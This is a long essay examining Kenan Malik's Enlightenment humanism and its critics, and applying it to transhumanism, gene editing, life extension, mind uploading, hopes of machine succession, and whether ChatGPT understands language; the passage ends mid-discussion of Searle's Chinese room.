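# Kenan Malik's humanism and the claims made for AI and transhumanism

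## Malik's humanism and the limits of natural science

Kenan Malik is a British writer and broadcaster known for his Observer column. He defends Enlightenment humanism, the tradition that trusts human reason and effort to improve the world, and has drawn on it in arguments about biotechnology, a posthuman future and artificial intelligence. He studied neurobiology at the University of Sussex and the history and philosophy of science at Imperial College London. *Man, Beast and Zombie* (2000) is about what science can and cannot tell us about human nature. His other books include *The Meaning of Race* (1996), *Strange Fruit* (2008), *The Quest for a Moral Compass* and, more recently, *Not So Black and White*, a history of race. In the 1980s he took part in far-left and antiracist campaigns. He saw the furore over Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses* as an early sign that much of the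 left was giving up on universal values.

### Exceptional, and all alike

In *The Meaning of Race*, in pages that a blog later reposted as *Humanism, Antihumanism & the Radical Tradition* (2013), Malik treats two ideas as central to humanism. One is human exceptionalism, the idea that humans are part of nature and subject to its laws, yet can use reason and social life to overcome constraints that nature places on them. The other is the unity of humankind, the idea that all humans have something in common. From the Enlightenment, he mainly takes the belief in emancipation, that people can rationally transform society by their own efforts. Humanists have disagreed about what humans have in common. David Hume thought human nature stayed the same in all nations and ages, while Marx thought it was a product of social relations, and so of history. Malik's own account relies heavily on history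 and society, and is closer to Marx's.

For Malik, no biological finding can remove the moral importance of the unity of humankind. In *On Science, Morality and Being Human*, Malik (2015) asks his audience to suppose that scientists found one race to be cognitively inferior, and that a cost-benefit analysis favoured enslaving it. He says there would still be a rational case for treating everyone equally, because all humans are autonomous moral agents.

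This raises a difficult question about humans who lack the capacity for reason. The psychologist Richard Ryder, who coined the word "speciesism", raised it in a BBC Radio 4 programme that Malik presented, preserved online as *Reformat of R4 'Analyis' transcript* (2006). Ryder said he had met many people with severe mental disabilities who could not hold a coherent conversation, let alone an abstract one, and that he would not dream of experimenting on them. If the capacity for reason is what separates us morally from chimpanzees, why would it be wrong to experiment on these people? A humanist can answer that moral status depends on the kind of creature someone is, whatever that person can do. But this answer bases moral status on species membership, which is what Ryder objects to.

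In the same programme, the literary scholar Robert Eaglestone relayed a related worry from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that once there is a criterion for being human, somebody can adjust it to exclude people. Malik replied that without a notion of common humanity you cannot include people either. His reply seems right about politics, since a law on equal rights needs some idea of whom it covers, but it doesn't settle where the criterion should lie.

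### Subject and object

*Why human agency matters* (2021) is the fullest short statement of the exceptionalist argument. The essay went online in March 2021 but first appeared in 2002, in a volume from the Engelsberg Seminar, and much of its wording is older still. Passages of it appear in *Hey scientist, we're special, so get used to it* (2000), in a talk that the Independent printed as *Why a man is not just another animal* (2001), and in an essay for the Autumn 2001 issue of New Humanist. Malik was answering the science of that time: E. O. Wilson's sociobiology, which sought biological explanations of social behaviour, and evolutionary psychology, which treats the mind as a set of mechanisms that natural selection shaped for life in the Stone Age.

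Malik starts from what he calls a paradox. Before modern science, people saw the universe as full of purpose. The scientific revolution succeeded by removing purpose, and scientists learned to treat organisms as machines. Malik means that they explain an ant without crediting it with self-consciousness, foresight or will, not that ants work like watches. But the scientists themselves have purposes, ask questions and choose between answers. The study of nature therefore depends on a division between a subject that thinks and an object that does not. This division is easy to maintain when the object is a rock or an ant, but it breaks down when scientists study human beings, who are then both subject and object.

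Malik's argument therefore centres on the distinction between objects and subjects. An object is only acted on by natural forces, whereas a subject thinks, chooses and to some extent shapes its own fate. Humans are both, and agency, in his sense, is their capacity as subjects to set their own ends and remake their circumstances. He also calls humans "transcendent", meaning that they can step back from their own viewpoint, or that of their culture or species, and examine it from outside. He says that he ascribes no spiritual properties to them. Malik writes that a beaver building a dam doesn't ask itself whether there is a better way of doing it. Humans do ask, and they have also worked out the structure of DNA and the composition of the sun, neither of which mattered to their ancestors' survival.

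I think the paradox, as Malik words it, proves less than he wants. An ophthalmologist uses eyes to study eyes, and nobody concludes that eyes are partly outside nature. Investigator and investigated are different roles, and one creature can play both. Malik also moves rather quickly from a fact about method, that biologists get on well without crediting animals with purposes, to a claim about animals, that they have no purposes.

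### Materialist, mechanistic, scientistic

Malik defends his view against any suspicion that it brings back the soul by distinguishing three meanings of "materialism". The word can mean that only physical stuff exists, that everything can be explained without the supernatural, or that natural science can explain everything, including mental and social life. Malik accepts the first two claims, which makes him a materialist. He rejects the third, which he calls mechanistic, because it leaves us able to see humans only as objects.

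Malik's best examples are social. Nato has a headquarters in Brussels, but it is not the building, its contents or its occupants. Racism and the number of offsides in a football match are not physical things either. All three still exist, because they have effects. Nato, for example, bombed Yugoslavia. Malik says such things are relationships between physical beings, with no "social atoms" behind them. Understanding them takes history, philosophy and the social sciences, which he considers no less rational than physics.

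Malik argues that mechanistic thinkers either deny human purpose or accept consciousness and then set it aside. Among those who deny it, the neuroscientist Colin Blakemore holds that the feeling of controlling an action is produced by brain machinery that evolved by natural selection because it was useful. The psychologist Susan Blackmore holds that there is no self in charge, only information-processing brains and self-replicating memes (units of culture). Steven Pinker, by contrast, accepts that moral reasoning depends on sentience and that nobody can explain sentience, but says this need not hold up the study of how the mind works. Malik approvingly quotes the neurologist Raymond Tallis, who compares this to starting to build a house at the second floor.

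The mechanistic view is closely related to scientism, the belief that natural science is the only route to knowledge of the real world. The New Atlantis' *The Folly of Scientism* cites the example of the chemist Peter Atkins, who in 1995 asserted the "universal competence" of science. Scientism is the broader view, and anyone who holds it must take a mechanistic view of the mind, at least if the mind is knowable at all. But someone could expect neuroscience to explain every thought and still believe that moral philosophy yields another kind of knowledge.

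Malik quotes Richard Dawkins saying that science is the only way to understand the real world. That view is scientism almost by definition, yet the word doesn't appear in *Why human agency matters*, the *New Humanist* essay, or even Malik's *Test-tube truths* (2011), where it would have fitted best. That piece criticises the neuroscientist Sam Harris, who argues that values are facts about the wellbeing of conscious creatures and that science can therefore settle moral disputes. Malik asks which experiment could show that morality concerns the wellbeing of conscious creatures and not, say, that of autonomous moral agents or of ecosystems. A brain scan can match a neural state to a way of living, but somebody has already judged whether that state counts as wellbeing. This argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on the claims that humans stand outside nature.

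Jeremy Stangroom attacks those claims in Butterflies and Wheels' *There is Something Wrong With Humanism*, a direct reply to the *New Humanist* essay. He finds no argument there that consciousness and agency lie beyond mechanistic explanation, only the familiar observation that we seem to have inner lives and that this is puzzling. He says it is too early to rule out that neuroscience will succeed with the mind as science has succeeded elsewhere, and that ruling it out because the result would be unwelcome means choosing the science on ideological grounds. He compares this temptation to Lysenkoism, the false theory of heredity that Soviet officials favoured because it suited their doctrine. The comparison is harsh, but the charge that Malik offers no argument is fair to the 2001 essay, though not to the 2002 one, which does contain an argument.

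### The argument from Nagel

Malik borrows it from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and aims it at people like Blakemore and Blackmore. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms survive and reproduce. It favours true beliefs only where truth helps.
2. So selection can install false beliefs. Those who call agency a useful illusion are relying on this.
3. If our cognitive capacities were simply evolved dispositions, we could not know which of them lead to true beliefs and which to false ones.
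4. The reasoning behind science, the theory of evolution included, draws on those same capacities.
5. So anyone who believes that humans are only sophisticated animals or machines has no grounds for confidence in that belief.
6. We do have grounds for trusting science. Therefore we are more than that, and act as subjects when we reason.

Naturalists, philosophers who think human reason is wholly a part of nature, accept the first two steps but attack the third. One reply is that natural selection will often favour reliable reasoning. W. V. Quine remarked in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds" that creatures who generalise badly tend to die before they reproduce. Malik concedes some of this, noting that a zebra that believed lions were friendly would not last long. The reply works well for beliefs about lions but less well for beliefs about quantum physics, which our ancestors could get wrong without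 harm.

A better reply is that evolved capacities can check one another. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A ruler shows that they are equal, though they still look unequal. People could find this out without transcending evolution, by comparing the results of two methods. Scientists do the same on a large scale, with instruments, repeated experiments and rivals who are eager to find mistakes. Malik can object that this checking also uses reason, so the defence of reason is circular. It is, but everyone faces that problem, since even a subject who has risen above biology must use reason to judge whether reason is reliable. Saying that reason comes from language and society, as Malik believes, would not help either, because societies have also instilled many falsehoods.

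The sixth step is open to a separate objection, because a belief can undermine our grounds for holding it and still be true. Nagel's conclusion was also more guarded than Malik's version of it. In *The Last Word* (1997), Nagel writes that he must be able to believe that the evolutionary explanation is consistent with his following the rules of logic because they are correct. When quoting this passage, Malik replaces the words about consistency with an ellipsis. In the full passage, Nagel allows that evolution may have produced creatures who reason well. He denies only that an evolutionary account could be our reason for trusting logic.

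Part of the argument survives. Blakemore and Blackmore say that selection has misled us about something as close to us as our own agency, so they need to give some explanation of why it has not also misled them about the reasoning behind that conclusion. Nagel's narrower point also survives. A mathematician checking a proof has to see whether each line follows from the ones before, and no description of the mathematician's brain can replace that check. On this reading, to be a subject is to answer to reasons. That is a real feature of human beings, and a mechanistic account that left it out would be incomplete. The argument leaves open whether natural science could explain how such creatures came about.

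### Do only humans make history?

Malik also defends exceptionalism on empirical grounds. He writes that chimpanzee behaviour has barely changed since the human and chimpanzee lines split about six or seven million years ago, while humans have gone from cave art to quantum physics. In his words, "All animals have an evolutionary past. Only humans make history." He attributes the difference to humans learning from earlier generations and improving on their work.

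Since he wrote that, biologists have learned a good deal about culture in other species. In 2011 Ellen Garland and colleagues reported that new humpback whale songs had spread from population to population across the South Pacific, replacing the old ones, so at least one animal tradition changes within a human lifetime. Two experiments from 2024 bear more directly on Malik's claim. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave sanctuary chimpanzees in Zambia a puzzle box that none of them solved in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others picked up the skill. Alice Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees and a two-step box. Untrained bees failed to open it alone, but about a third of those that watched a trained demonstrator learned to. Also in 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genetic and behavioural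 records from chimpanzee sites across Africa and found that the most complex tool-using techniques tend to occur in populations linked by past migration. One would expect that pattern if chimpanzees had built up techniques by borrowing.

The strong claim, that animals only ever act out what selection gave them, is therefore wrong, but a narrower version holds up well. In both puzzle-box experiments, the human experimenters came up with the invention, and the animals passed on a skill they had not managed to discover themselves. The long record also supports Malik's view. Julio Mercader and colleagues described in 2007 stone tools that chimpanzees in Ivory Coast had used to crack nuts 4,300 years ago, much as chimpanzees there do now. No other species is known to keep building on its improvements without apparent limit, or to argue over whether the results were worth having. Still, this looks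 more like an enormous difference of degree in cumulative learning, plus language, than a border between objects and subjects. Malik needs that border to argue that the tools of natural science stop working when applied to humans.

Years before these studies, the philosopher Hugh Lawson-Tancred argued in *Losing both soul and self* (2000) that if both humans and chimpanzees engage in tribal violence, we can surely learn something from chimpanzees about restraining it in ourselves, even if some aspects of human violence remain unexplained. On this view, Malik was wrong to dismiss evidence from primates merely because they lack reason and language.

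### The reception of *Man, Beast and Zombie*

Lawson-Tancred wrote the most hostile review of Malik's book, but even he had little quarrel with its history. The book tells how Enlightenment universalism decayed into nineteenth-century race science, how revulsion at Nazism then made culture the preferred explanation of everything, and how biological explanations returned in the 1970s. He thought the pages on race science were among the best, but he rejected the book's conclusion. He pointed out that reducing psychology to lower-level sciences would not abolish it, just as saying what a thing is made of does not abolish the thing. The laws linking one level of explanation to the next would, he argued, preserve all the richness Malik fears losing. This is probably the most serious objection anyone made to the book, because Malik often writes as though explaining a person in physical terms meant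 no longer seeing them as a subject.

Scientists and clinicians divided along other lines. The geneticist Gabriel Dover, in Times Higher Education's *Agonising nature of humans* (2001), agreed that the claims of evolutionary psychology are truisms at best, and liked Malik's proposal that the mind is an interaction between biological, social and historical forces rather than a thing inside the head. The clinical psychologist Keith Harris, in *Man, Beast, and Zombie* (2003), described himself as a follower of evolutionary psychology and denied that it limits human agency in any important way, but he admitted that its followers had not explained especially well how evolved minds choose freely. He was most impressed by Malik's distinction between causes, which may be enough to explain animal behaviour, and reasons, which human action also has.

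In his review *Man, Beast and Zombie* (2000), Anthony Campbell found that Malik's book challenged ideas he had held for years, but he thought it came close to dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are separate kinds of thing. If evolution made the human body but society made the human mind, it is hard to say how the two connect. Jonathan Rée, whose review the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick reposted in *Man, Beast and Zombie, 2 reviews* (2001), thought Malik avoided this problem. He wrote that Malik's "subjective reasons" rest on nothing more mysterious than social relationships that developed through history and language. But he doubted whether the peace Malik offered between Darwinists and humanists could last, since the two sides differ more in point of view than in theory. The journalist Bryan Appleyard, in *The Owl of Minerva Flies at Dusk*, called the book thoughtful and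 important but wished it were half as long.

### Cultural pessimism

In Prospect's *Against Dr Panglum* (2001), Tallis, the book's warmest reviewer, singled out another of its theses, that a political retreat from Enlightenment rationalism and the idea of progress "opened up the space for a mechanistic view of the world". Two world wars, the Holocaust and the gulags left people doubting that human reason does any good. Malik called this the Fall of Man in a 2011 talk, *The Search for Ethical Concrete*. He argues that once people had lost confidence in themselves, the idea that they were only animals or machines began to sound plausible. The same loss of confidence underlies the fear of biotechnology in writers such as Francis Fukuyama.

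Malik argues in his New Humanist essay that mechanistic views became fashionable because of antihumanist feeling and "not because of advances in science". *Why human agency matters* makes a weaker and much more plausible claim, that this feeling was only part of the cause, alongside scientific and philosophical reasons that he leaves unexplored.

Malik quotes Michael Ignatieff and the ecologist Murray Bookchin on the decline of human self-confidence, but they describe the mood without connecting it to what scientists came to think. The evolutionary biologist Rob Foley offers better evidence, since he writes from inside the field that the twentieth century dented "human self-esteem" and changed how scientists saw the gap between people and apes. The history of race science is stronger evidence still. As Tallis summarises it, the death camps, not new findings, discredited racial theory. In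 1962 the anthropologist Carleton Coon argued that *Homo sapiens* had evolved five separate times, and colleagues buried the book because its implications made them uncomfortable. When others proposed a single African origin, the idea won acceptance on weak evidence. Political feeling can evidently change scientific opinion about human nature. It can also make that opinion more accurate, since genetic evidence has since borne out a mainly African origin.

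Showing that pessimism did the same for the mechanistic view would take evidence, such as signs that gloomier scientists were more likely to hold it or that it spread sooner in countries where faith in progress had collapsed. Malik offers no such evidence in these essays, and some of the history counts against his view. As Lawson-Tancred noticed, La Mettrie published *L'Homme Machine* ("man a machine") in the middle of the confident eighteenth century. The digital computer, the double helix and Noam Chomsky's attack on behaviourism all date from the 1940s and 1950s, well before sociobiology, and they gave people good scientific reasons to think that biology and computation might explain the mind. Pinker, perhaps the best-known populariser of evolutionary psychology, later wrote two books arguing that reason has made human life better, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) and *Enlightenment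 Now* (2018).

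## Posthuman futures and transhumanist claims

Transhumanists fit Malik's theory of cultural pessimism even less well than Pinker does. They favour using technology to surpass human biological limits. Most take a mechanistic view of the mind, yet few people have more faith in what humans can achieve. They look forward to posthumans, beings descended from humans or made by them, with capacities far beyond those of humans. But people who dread that future also use the word "posthuman", and some scholars use it to mean something else.

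### Three uses of one word

Francis Fukuyama, the political economist who wrote "The End of History?", uses the term "posthuman" as a warning. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), quoted in a First Things article of the same title, he fears that biotechnology will alter human nature and so begin a "'posthuman' stage of history".

Academic posthumanists, mostly in the humanities, reject the idea that humans stand apart from animals and machines. In *Against Posthumanism*, Gare (2021), a hostile critic, traces the school to Michel Foucault's proclamation of the death of man, Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" and Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). According to *The discipline and the normative deficit* (2024), transhumanists think humans will become posthuman gradually, as apes became human. Posthumanists instead take "becoming posthuman" to mean becoming something other than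 human.

Analysts dispute whether transhumanism is a kind of humanism. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, some see it as a symptom of humanism's exhaustion and others as "humanism on steroids". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the movement's leading academic, is certain that it is a kind of humanism. His *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) traces it to the "rational humanism" of Francis Bacon, Kant and Condorcet, a lineage that Malik would largely accept as his own.

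Malik was arguing against academic posthumanism before most of it was written. He wrote in *New Humanist* that postmodernists treat the human subject as a myth that Europe imposed on the people it colonised, and that they distrust the subject as much as mechanists do. His answer in *The Meaning of Race* is that anticolonial radicals such as Frantz Fanon condemned Europe for betraying humanist ideals, not for having them.

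### Malik against Fukuyama

Fukuyama worries about drugs that reshape personality, much longer lives and the genetic improvement of children. His reason in each case is that human values and rights depend on human nature, which depends on biology, so tampering with biology could destroy the basis of rights. He therefore wants states to block any technology that might disrupt the unity or continuity of human nature.

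In *Why human agency matters*, Malik rejects the first step in Fukuyama's argument. He argues that human values come from our capacity to transcend our nature and are not fixed in it. He cites Fukuyama's own concession that violence may be natural to humans, but that the propensity to control it is natural too, and that people can reason about their situation and make rules to restrain violence. If both tendencies are natural, people cannot learn from nature which to favour and have to decide for themselves.

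Malik also denies that nature deserves deference. Fukuyama sees "good prudential reasons to defer to the natural order of things", and Malik asks why that order should be better than what humans create. He argues that we need medicine only because nature has left us with badly designed bodies, prone to backaches, cancers and depression. He quotes John Stuart Mill, who asked what "all the arts of life" are for if the artificial is no better than the natural. Malik thinks people look to nature for moral certainty because they have lost faith in their own ability to create values. He sees the same desire for certainty in the activist Jeremy Rifkin, who complains that genetic engineering leaves no special boundaries between living things to respect.

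Malik and Fukuyama are closer on prudence than Malik suggests, since Fukuyama's sentence goes on to warn only against "casual intervention". Some transhumanists take this warning more seriously than Malik does. In "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009), Bostrom and Anders Sandberg recommend asking why evolution has not already produced a proposed enhancement. Sometimes the answer is reassuring. For example, a brain that used more energy would have starved our ancestors but would not starve us. Where there is no reassuring answer, they advise caution.

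The harder problem for Malik is that the capacity to rise above nature depends on a working brain. A drug that left everyone placid and incurious, like soma in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, would damage the capacity from which he says values come. In Malik's terms, Fukuyama's fear therefore still supports a case against technologies that weaken people's ability to reason and choose, but no longer a general defence of human nature as it is.

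*Natural Right and Biotechnology*, in the Claremont Review of Books, raises a different worry, that without standards in God or nature, nothing would stop a Nietzschean superman from imposing his will on everyone else. On Malik's premises, other people must stop him, through argument and institutions. Appeals to nature have a poor record of preventing such domination, since slaveholders made them too, even if argument and institutions may sound like weak protection. A Prospect review of Fukuyama's book adds that equal dignity was never an empirical fact, and that people can uphold it while knowing how unequally nature has endowed them.

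### Denying agency and fearing it

Malik compares Fukuyama with the sociobiologists, who seem to be his opposites, and writes, "While one side denies human agency, the other fears it." The first side is E. O. Wilson and the evolutionary psychologists. Fukuyama and Jonathan Sacks, then Britain's chief rabbi, accept that people can remake their world but expect them to do harm with that power. Malik attributes both attitudes to cultural pessimism.

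The phrase is neat but unfair to Fukuyama, who held up Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority as a model. Its doctors, scientists and lay members decide together what fertility clinics and researchers may do. A society that debates a technology and forbids it exercises agency just as much as one that adopts it. The pairing also doesn't account for the transhumanists, who often describe the mind as a machine and still want humans to take charge of their own evolution.

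### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom's "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", written in 2006, is the most careful statement of what transhumanists hope for. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond the maximum that any current human could reach without new technology. The three capacities he considers are healthspan (the ability to stay healthy and active), cognition and emotion. He argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it could be very good for a human being to become posthuman. He doesn't claim that all such lives would be good or that everyone should want one.

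Bostrom argues that people already value better health, a clearer mind and a greater capacity for joy, and that nothing suggests further gains would stop being valuable exactly at the limits of present human ability. He asks the reader to imagine gradual improvements, beginning with a cured knee. In a passage quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, the reader has turned 170, feels stronger than ever and listens to music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Bostrom is persuasive about the early improvements, but the later ones are extrapolation. Some goods may also depend on limits. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that athletics would be pointless for gods who could run at any speed.

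Malik does not appear to have replied directly to the transhumanists. His essays on human agency, gene editing, effective altruism and AI do not mention Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, brain implants or mind uploading. He has written about gene editing and the prospect of superintelligent machines, but how his humanism bears on other transhumanist ideas must be inferred from his premises.

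Those premises bring Malik close to Bostrom's position. In "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), Bostrom calls human nature "dynamic, partially human-made, and improvable", a description Malik could also have written. They disagree about the mind, which Malik will not treat as a machine to copy or upgrade, and about progress, which he sees chiefly as social change that people bring about together. In *Ineffective Altruism*, Malik (2023) criticises a movement of philanthropists for "dismissing collective action for social change in favour of individual activity", and he might say the same of people who hope to buy better bodies.

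### Curing an inherited disease

Malik has written directly about gene editing. Critics object that germline editing, which alters an egg, sperm or embryo, burdens later generations with changes they never agreed to. In *Designer Babies and Dystopian Visions*, Malik (2018) answered that refusing to edit also affects them. If doctors could safely remove the gene that causes cystic fibrosis, leaving it in place would condemn people to a wretched illness. Malik kept to this view four months later, when He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos. In *On the Ethics of CRISPR*, Malik (2018) accepted that He Jiankui had been reckless, because he had disabled a normal gene to protect the girls from HIV, which neither had. But Malik warned against turning the condemnation of He Jiankui into an attack on genome editing as a whole.

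The principle is sound, but cystic fibrosis is a weaker example than it looks, because most couples who carry the gene can already have a healthy child by testing IVF embryos and choosing an unaffected one. Malik's forecasts have held up less well than the principle. In July 2018 he saw "no prospect of gene-edited humans in the near future" and thought it would be a long time before anyone could contemplate human therapies. The birth of the gene-edited twins became public that November, and in 2023 British regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits a patient's own blood stem cells. By late 2025, according to UnHerd (2025), the start-up Preventive was looking for a country that would let it engineer babies.

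Malik's doubts about enhancement are practical, not moral. He argues that many genes shape intelligence, so raising it would mean altering hundreds of them, with unknown side effects, and he thinks filling a house with books would do far more. The genetics is broadly right, but the claim about books is less secure, because parents who own many books also pass on their genes and the benefits of their schooling. The New Atlantis' *Human Nature is Here to Stay* argues more broadly that, because human biology is so complex, both enthusiasts and critics exaggerate how much biotechnology can change our nature.

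Some people now want human enhancement as a protection against AI. Mother Jones (2026) profiles Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years working on how to stop AI from destroying humankind and concluded that nobody alive is clever enough to do it. He now promotes genetic engineering to produce people who are. Malik regards the dangers of AI as social problems, so this would look to him like giving up on the humans who already exist.

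### Extending life

Nothing in Malik's humanism makes the present human lifespan sacred. If medicine may correct nature's poor design of the heart, it may also correct ageing. Malik could add that most of the gain in life expectancy so far came from social progress. Prospect's *Billionaires want to abolish death* notes that life expectancy stayed at around 30 from the Neolithic until about 250 years ago, mainly because so many children died. BioEdge's *The transhumanist project and personal autonomy* (2026) quotes the writer Paul Graham Raven, who observes that technologies for improving human life, such as clean water, already exist.

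Transhumanists can accept all of this and still ask why the work should stop there. Clean water does little for a woman of 95 with failing kidneys. The fight against ageing also need not be a private project for billionaires. In Bostrom's "Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), a kingdom has fed thousands of people a day to a dragon for centuries, and its sages teach acceptance. The people finally demand action, and the whole kingdom pays for the weapon that kills the dragon. The dragon stands for ageing, and the kingdom defeats it through the kind of collective action that Malik admires.

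Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should want to live forever. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become unbearably dull for anyone who kept the same character. Thomas Nagel wondered in reply whether Williams was simply more easily bored. A writer in the New Statesman (2019) pointed out that someone might always choose another week over death in five minutes and still be appalled by the thought of living forever. The case for life extension requires only that people keep choosing another week. Fukuyama's fear that older societies will grow rigid is a better objection, but there is little evidence for it. According to the Prospect review, Britain was the oldest society in the world during the swinging 1960s, while conservative Japan was among the youngest.

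### Uploading a mind

Kurzweil predicts that people will escape death by transferring their memories, personality and skills to a computer. Prospect's *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"* treats this hope with some scorn. The technology is far off. Scientists finished a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain only in 2024, and that brain has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

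Malik would probably object to mind uploading on the grounds that even a perfect scan of a brain would leave out much of what makes a person, since he believes the mind is an interaction between biology, society and history. This objection is weaker than it seems, because emigrants also leave a society behind but keep what they got from it as memory, language and habit. An upload that could talk, quarrel and vote might re-enter social life in the same way. Malik's own example of Nato supports the case for uploading, since Nato moved its headquarters from Paris to Brussels in 1967 and remained Nato. If minds, like Nato, consist of relationships, they might survive a change of material.

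Identity is a more serious difficulty, and it does not depend on Malik's arguments. If the original person survives the scan, there are two people with the same memories, whose experiences immediately begin to differ. The philosopher Susan Schneider says in Engelsberg Ideas' *Humanity's undying quest for immortality* that the process would create "a digital double" and would not make anyone immortal. John Locke's theory that consciousness makes the self, mentioned in a New Statesman essay on digital remains (2025), does not settle which person is the original, since both remember the same life.

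In another version of Kurzweil's idea, described in The American Conservative, implants gradually replace the brain, so a second person never appears. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further and argued that identity is not what matters in survival, so a double who carried on one's memories and plans might be about as good as surviving. Neither reply shows that the result would be conscious. Hayles, who is in the opposite camp to Malik, also rejects the hope of leaving the body behind, because she thinks human thought depends on having a body.

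### Machine successors

Some technologists expect machines to take over from humans altogether, and a few welcome it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. Elon Musk has called humanity a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). The Irish Times article *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) finds this worrying and compares Musk's ideas to those of Nick Land, a philosopher of accelerating capitalism. Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, now famous for warning that AI will kill everyone, once hoped for digital beings who would replace humans or merge with them.

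The anthropology blog CASTAC (2017) argues that transhumanism leads here when thinkers such as Ben Goertzel and Bostrom take it to its logical conclusion, because human flourishing is then no longer the central concern. That is unfair to Bostrom, who warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) of a future full of technological marvels with nobody conscious left to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. A critic in Literary Review's *Made in Heaven* blames humanism itself, claiming that humanists love an ideal creature and despise the real one. The charge does not apply to Malik, who values people as they are for their ability to change their world together.

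Malik has written about whether such machines are coming, but not about whether they would be worthy heirs. Malik (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation*, called machine power over humans "speculation unwarranted by current developments", and Malik (2024), in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, thought superintelligent machines were a long way off. One can still infer an answer to the second question from his premises. A machine that was only an object could not carry on human history, however much it achieved, because nobody would be there to choose its ends. A machine that was a subject would be harder for him to dismiss, since he bases equality on autonomous moral agency, not biology. But moral standing gives no one a right to replace others. If a few engineers decided on everybody's behalf that humans should make way, they would be treating people as objects.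 Malik's principles would give much less reason to object if humanity as a whole freely chose to have no more biological children.

### Remaking oneself as an exercise of agency

The transhumanists' best reply to Malik draws on his own claim that humans, as subjects, can "transform our selves, our natures, our world". Bostrom opens his history with the claim that the desire for new capacities is as old as the species. By Malik's standard, a person who chooses a better memory or a longer life seems to be a model humanist. The journalist Black (2017) makes this argument in openly humanist terms in *Gene editing*.

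In *Homo Deus*, which Chace quotes in *Week Three*, Harari argues that once people can redesign their will, it can no longer be the ultimate source of meaning and authority, because they can always change what they want. Yet people already work on their own desires when they give up smoking or train themselves to be patient, and they judge each change by values they keep for the time being. Harari's problem arises only for someone who could change all their desires and values at once, with no settled value left to guide the choice.

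Reshaping other people is harder to defend as agency. Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* that parents who design a child's talents make themselves co-authors of a life that should be the child's own. He exempted the prevention of serious disease, because parents can presume that the child would agree. Editing out cystic fibrosis, which Malik defends, passes this test, but choosing a child's temperament might not. Malik answers the consent objection by saying that doing nothing also affects the child, but this would not be enough to justify choosing a temperament.

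Agency in Malik's sense is also collective, and transhumanists disagree on this point. Marginal Revolution's *Critique of transhumanism* (2010) reprints a passage in which James Hughes, a transhumanist who wants public provision of enhancements, warned that belief in human perfectibility can justify "technocratic authoritarianism". He thought that even libertarian transhumanists who hoped for government by kindly superintelligences were repeating old arguments for totalitarian rule. Malik could accept Hughes's programme of public debate and equal access without giving up any of his own premises, but not rule by superior beings, because the people they governed would no longer be making their own history.

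## Whether AI systems understand, and the case against hype

Malik's doubt that machine successors are on their way rests largely on an argument about meaning. Eleven days after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Malik (2022) argued in *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine* that the chatbot imitates human language without understanding it. He had asked ChatGPT to write the opening of a sceptical article about itself in his style, used the result as his first paragraph, and thought it stolid but impressive.

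### The argument from meaning

His reasoning has five steps, the fourth of which he leaves unstated:

1. A computer transforms strings of symbols by following rules or finding statistical patterns.
2. Neither the rules nor the patterns fix what the symbols mean.
3. Humans get meaning from living as embodied, social beings among others who think, feel and talk.
4. ChatGPT has no such life.
5. So its words mean nothing to it, however well they read to us.

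The third step concerns how humans acquire meaning, but Malik's conclusion also requires that nothing could acquire it in another way, and he gives no argument for that. People learn many words without perceiving what the words stand for. In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a girl blind from birth who used "look" and "see" sensibly by the age of three. When an adult told her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds raised their faces. Kelli, unlike ChatGPT, had hands and a family, so her case shows that meaning can extend well beyond the senses but not that it can do without them.

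### The Chinese room

Malik's second step comes, directly or indirectly, from the philosopher John Searle, whom he doesn't name. In 1980 Searle imagined himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules for matching the shapes and passes back characters that are good answers. He seems to know Chinese but doesn't understand a word of it. A computer running a program does only what Searle does in the room, so he concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

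According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, John Searle was answering a group at Yale who claimed that their program understood simple stories, such as one about a restaurant visit. His wider target was "strong AI", which he summed up in Scientific American (1990) as the view that "the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware."

The most common reply, known as the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. David Cole and Ned Block objected that there would then be two speakers in one head. If somebody asked Searle in Chinese what he had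 eaten for breakfast, the program would produce the answer without using his own memories. His failure to understand the conversation would not show whether the other speaker understood it.

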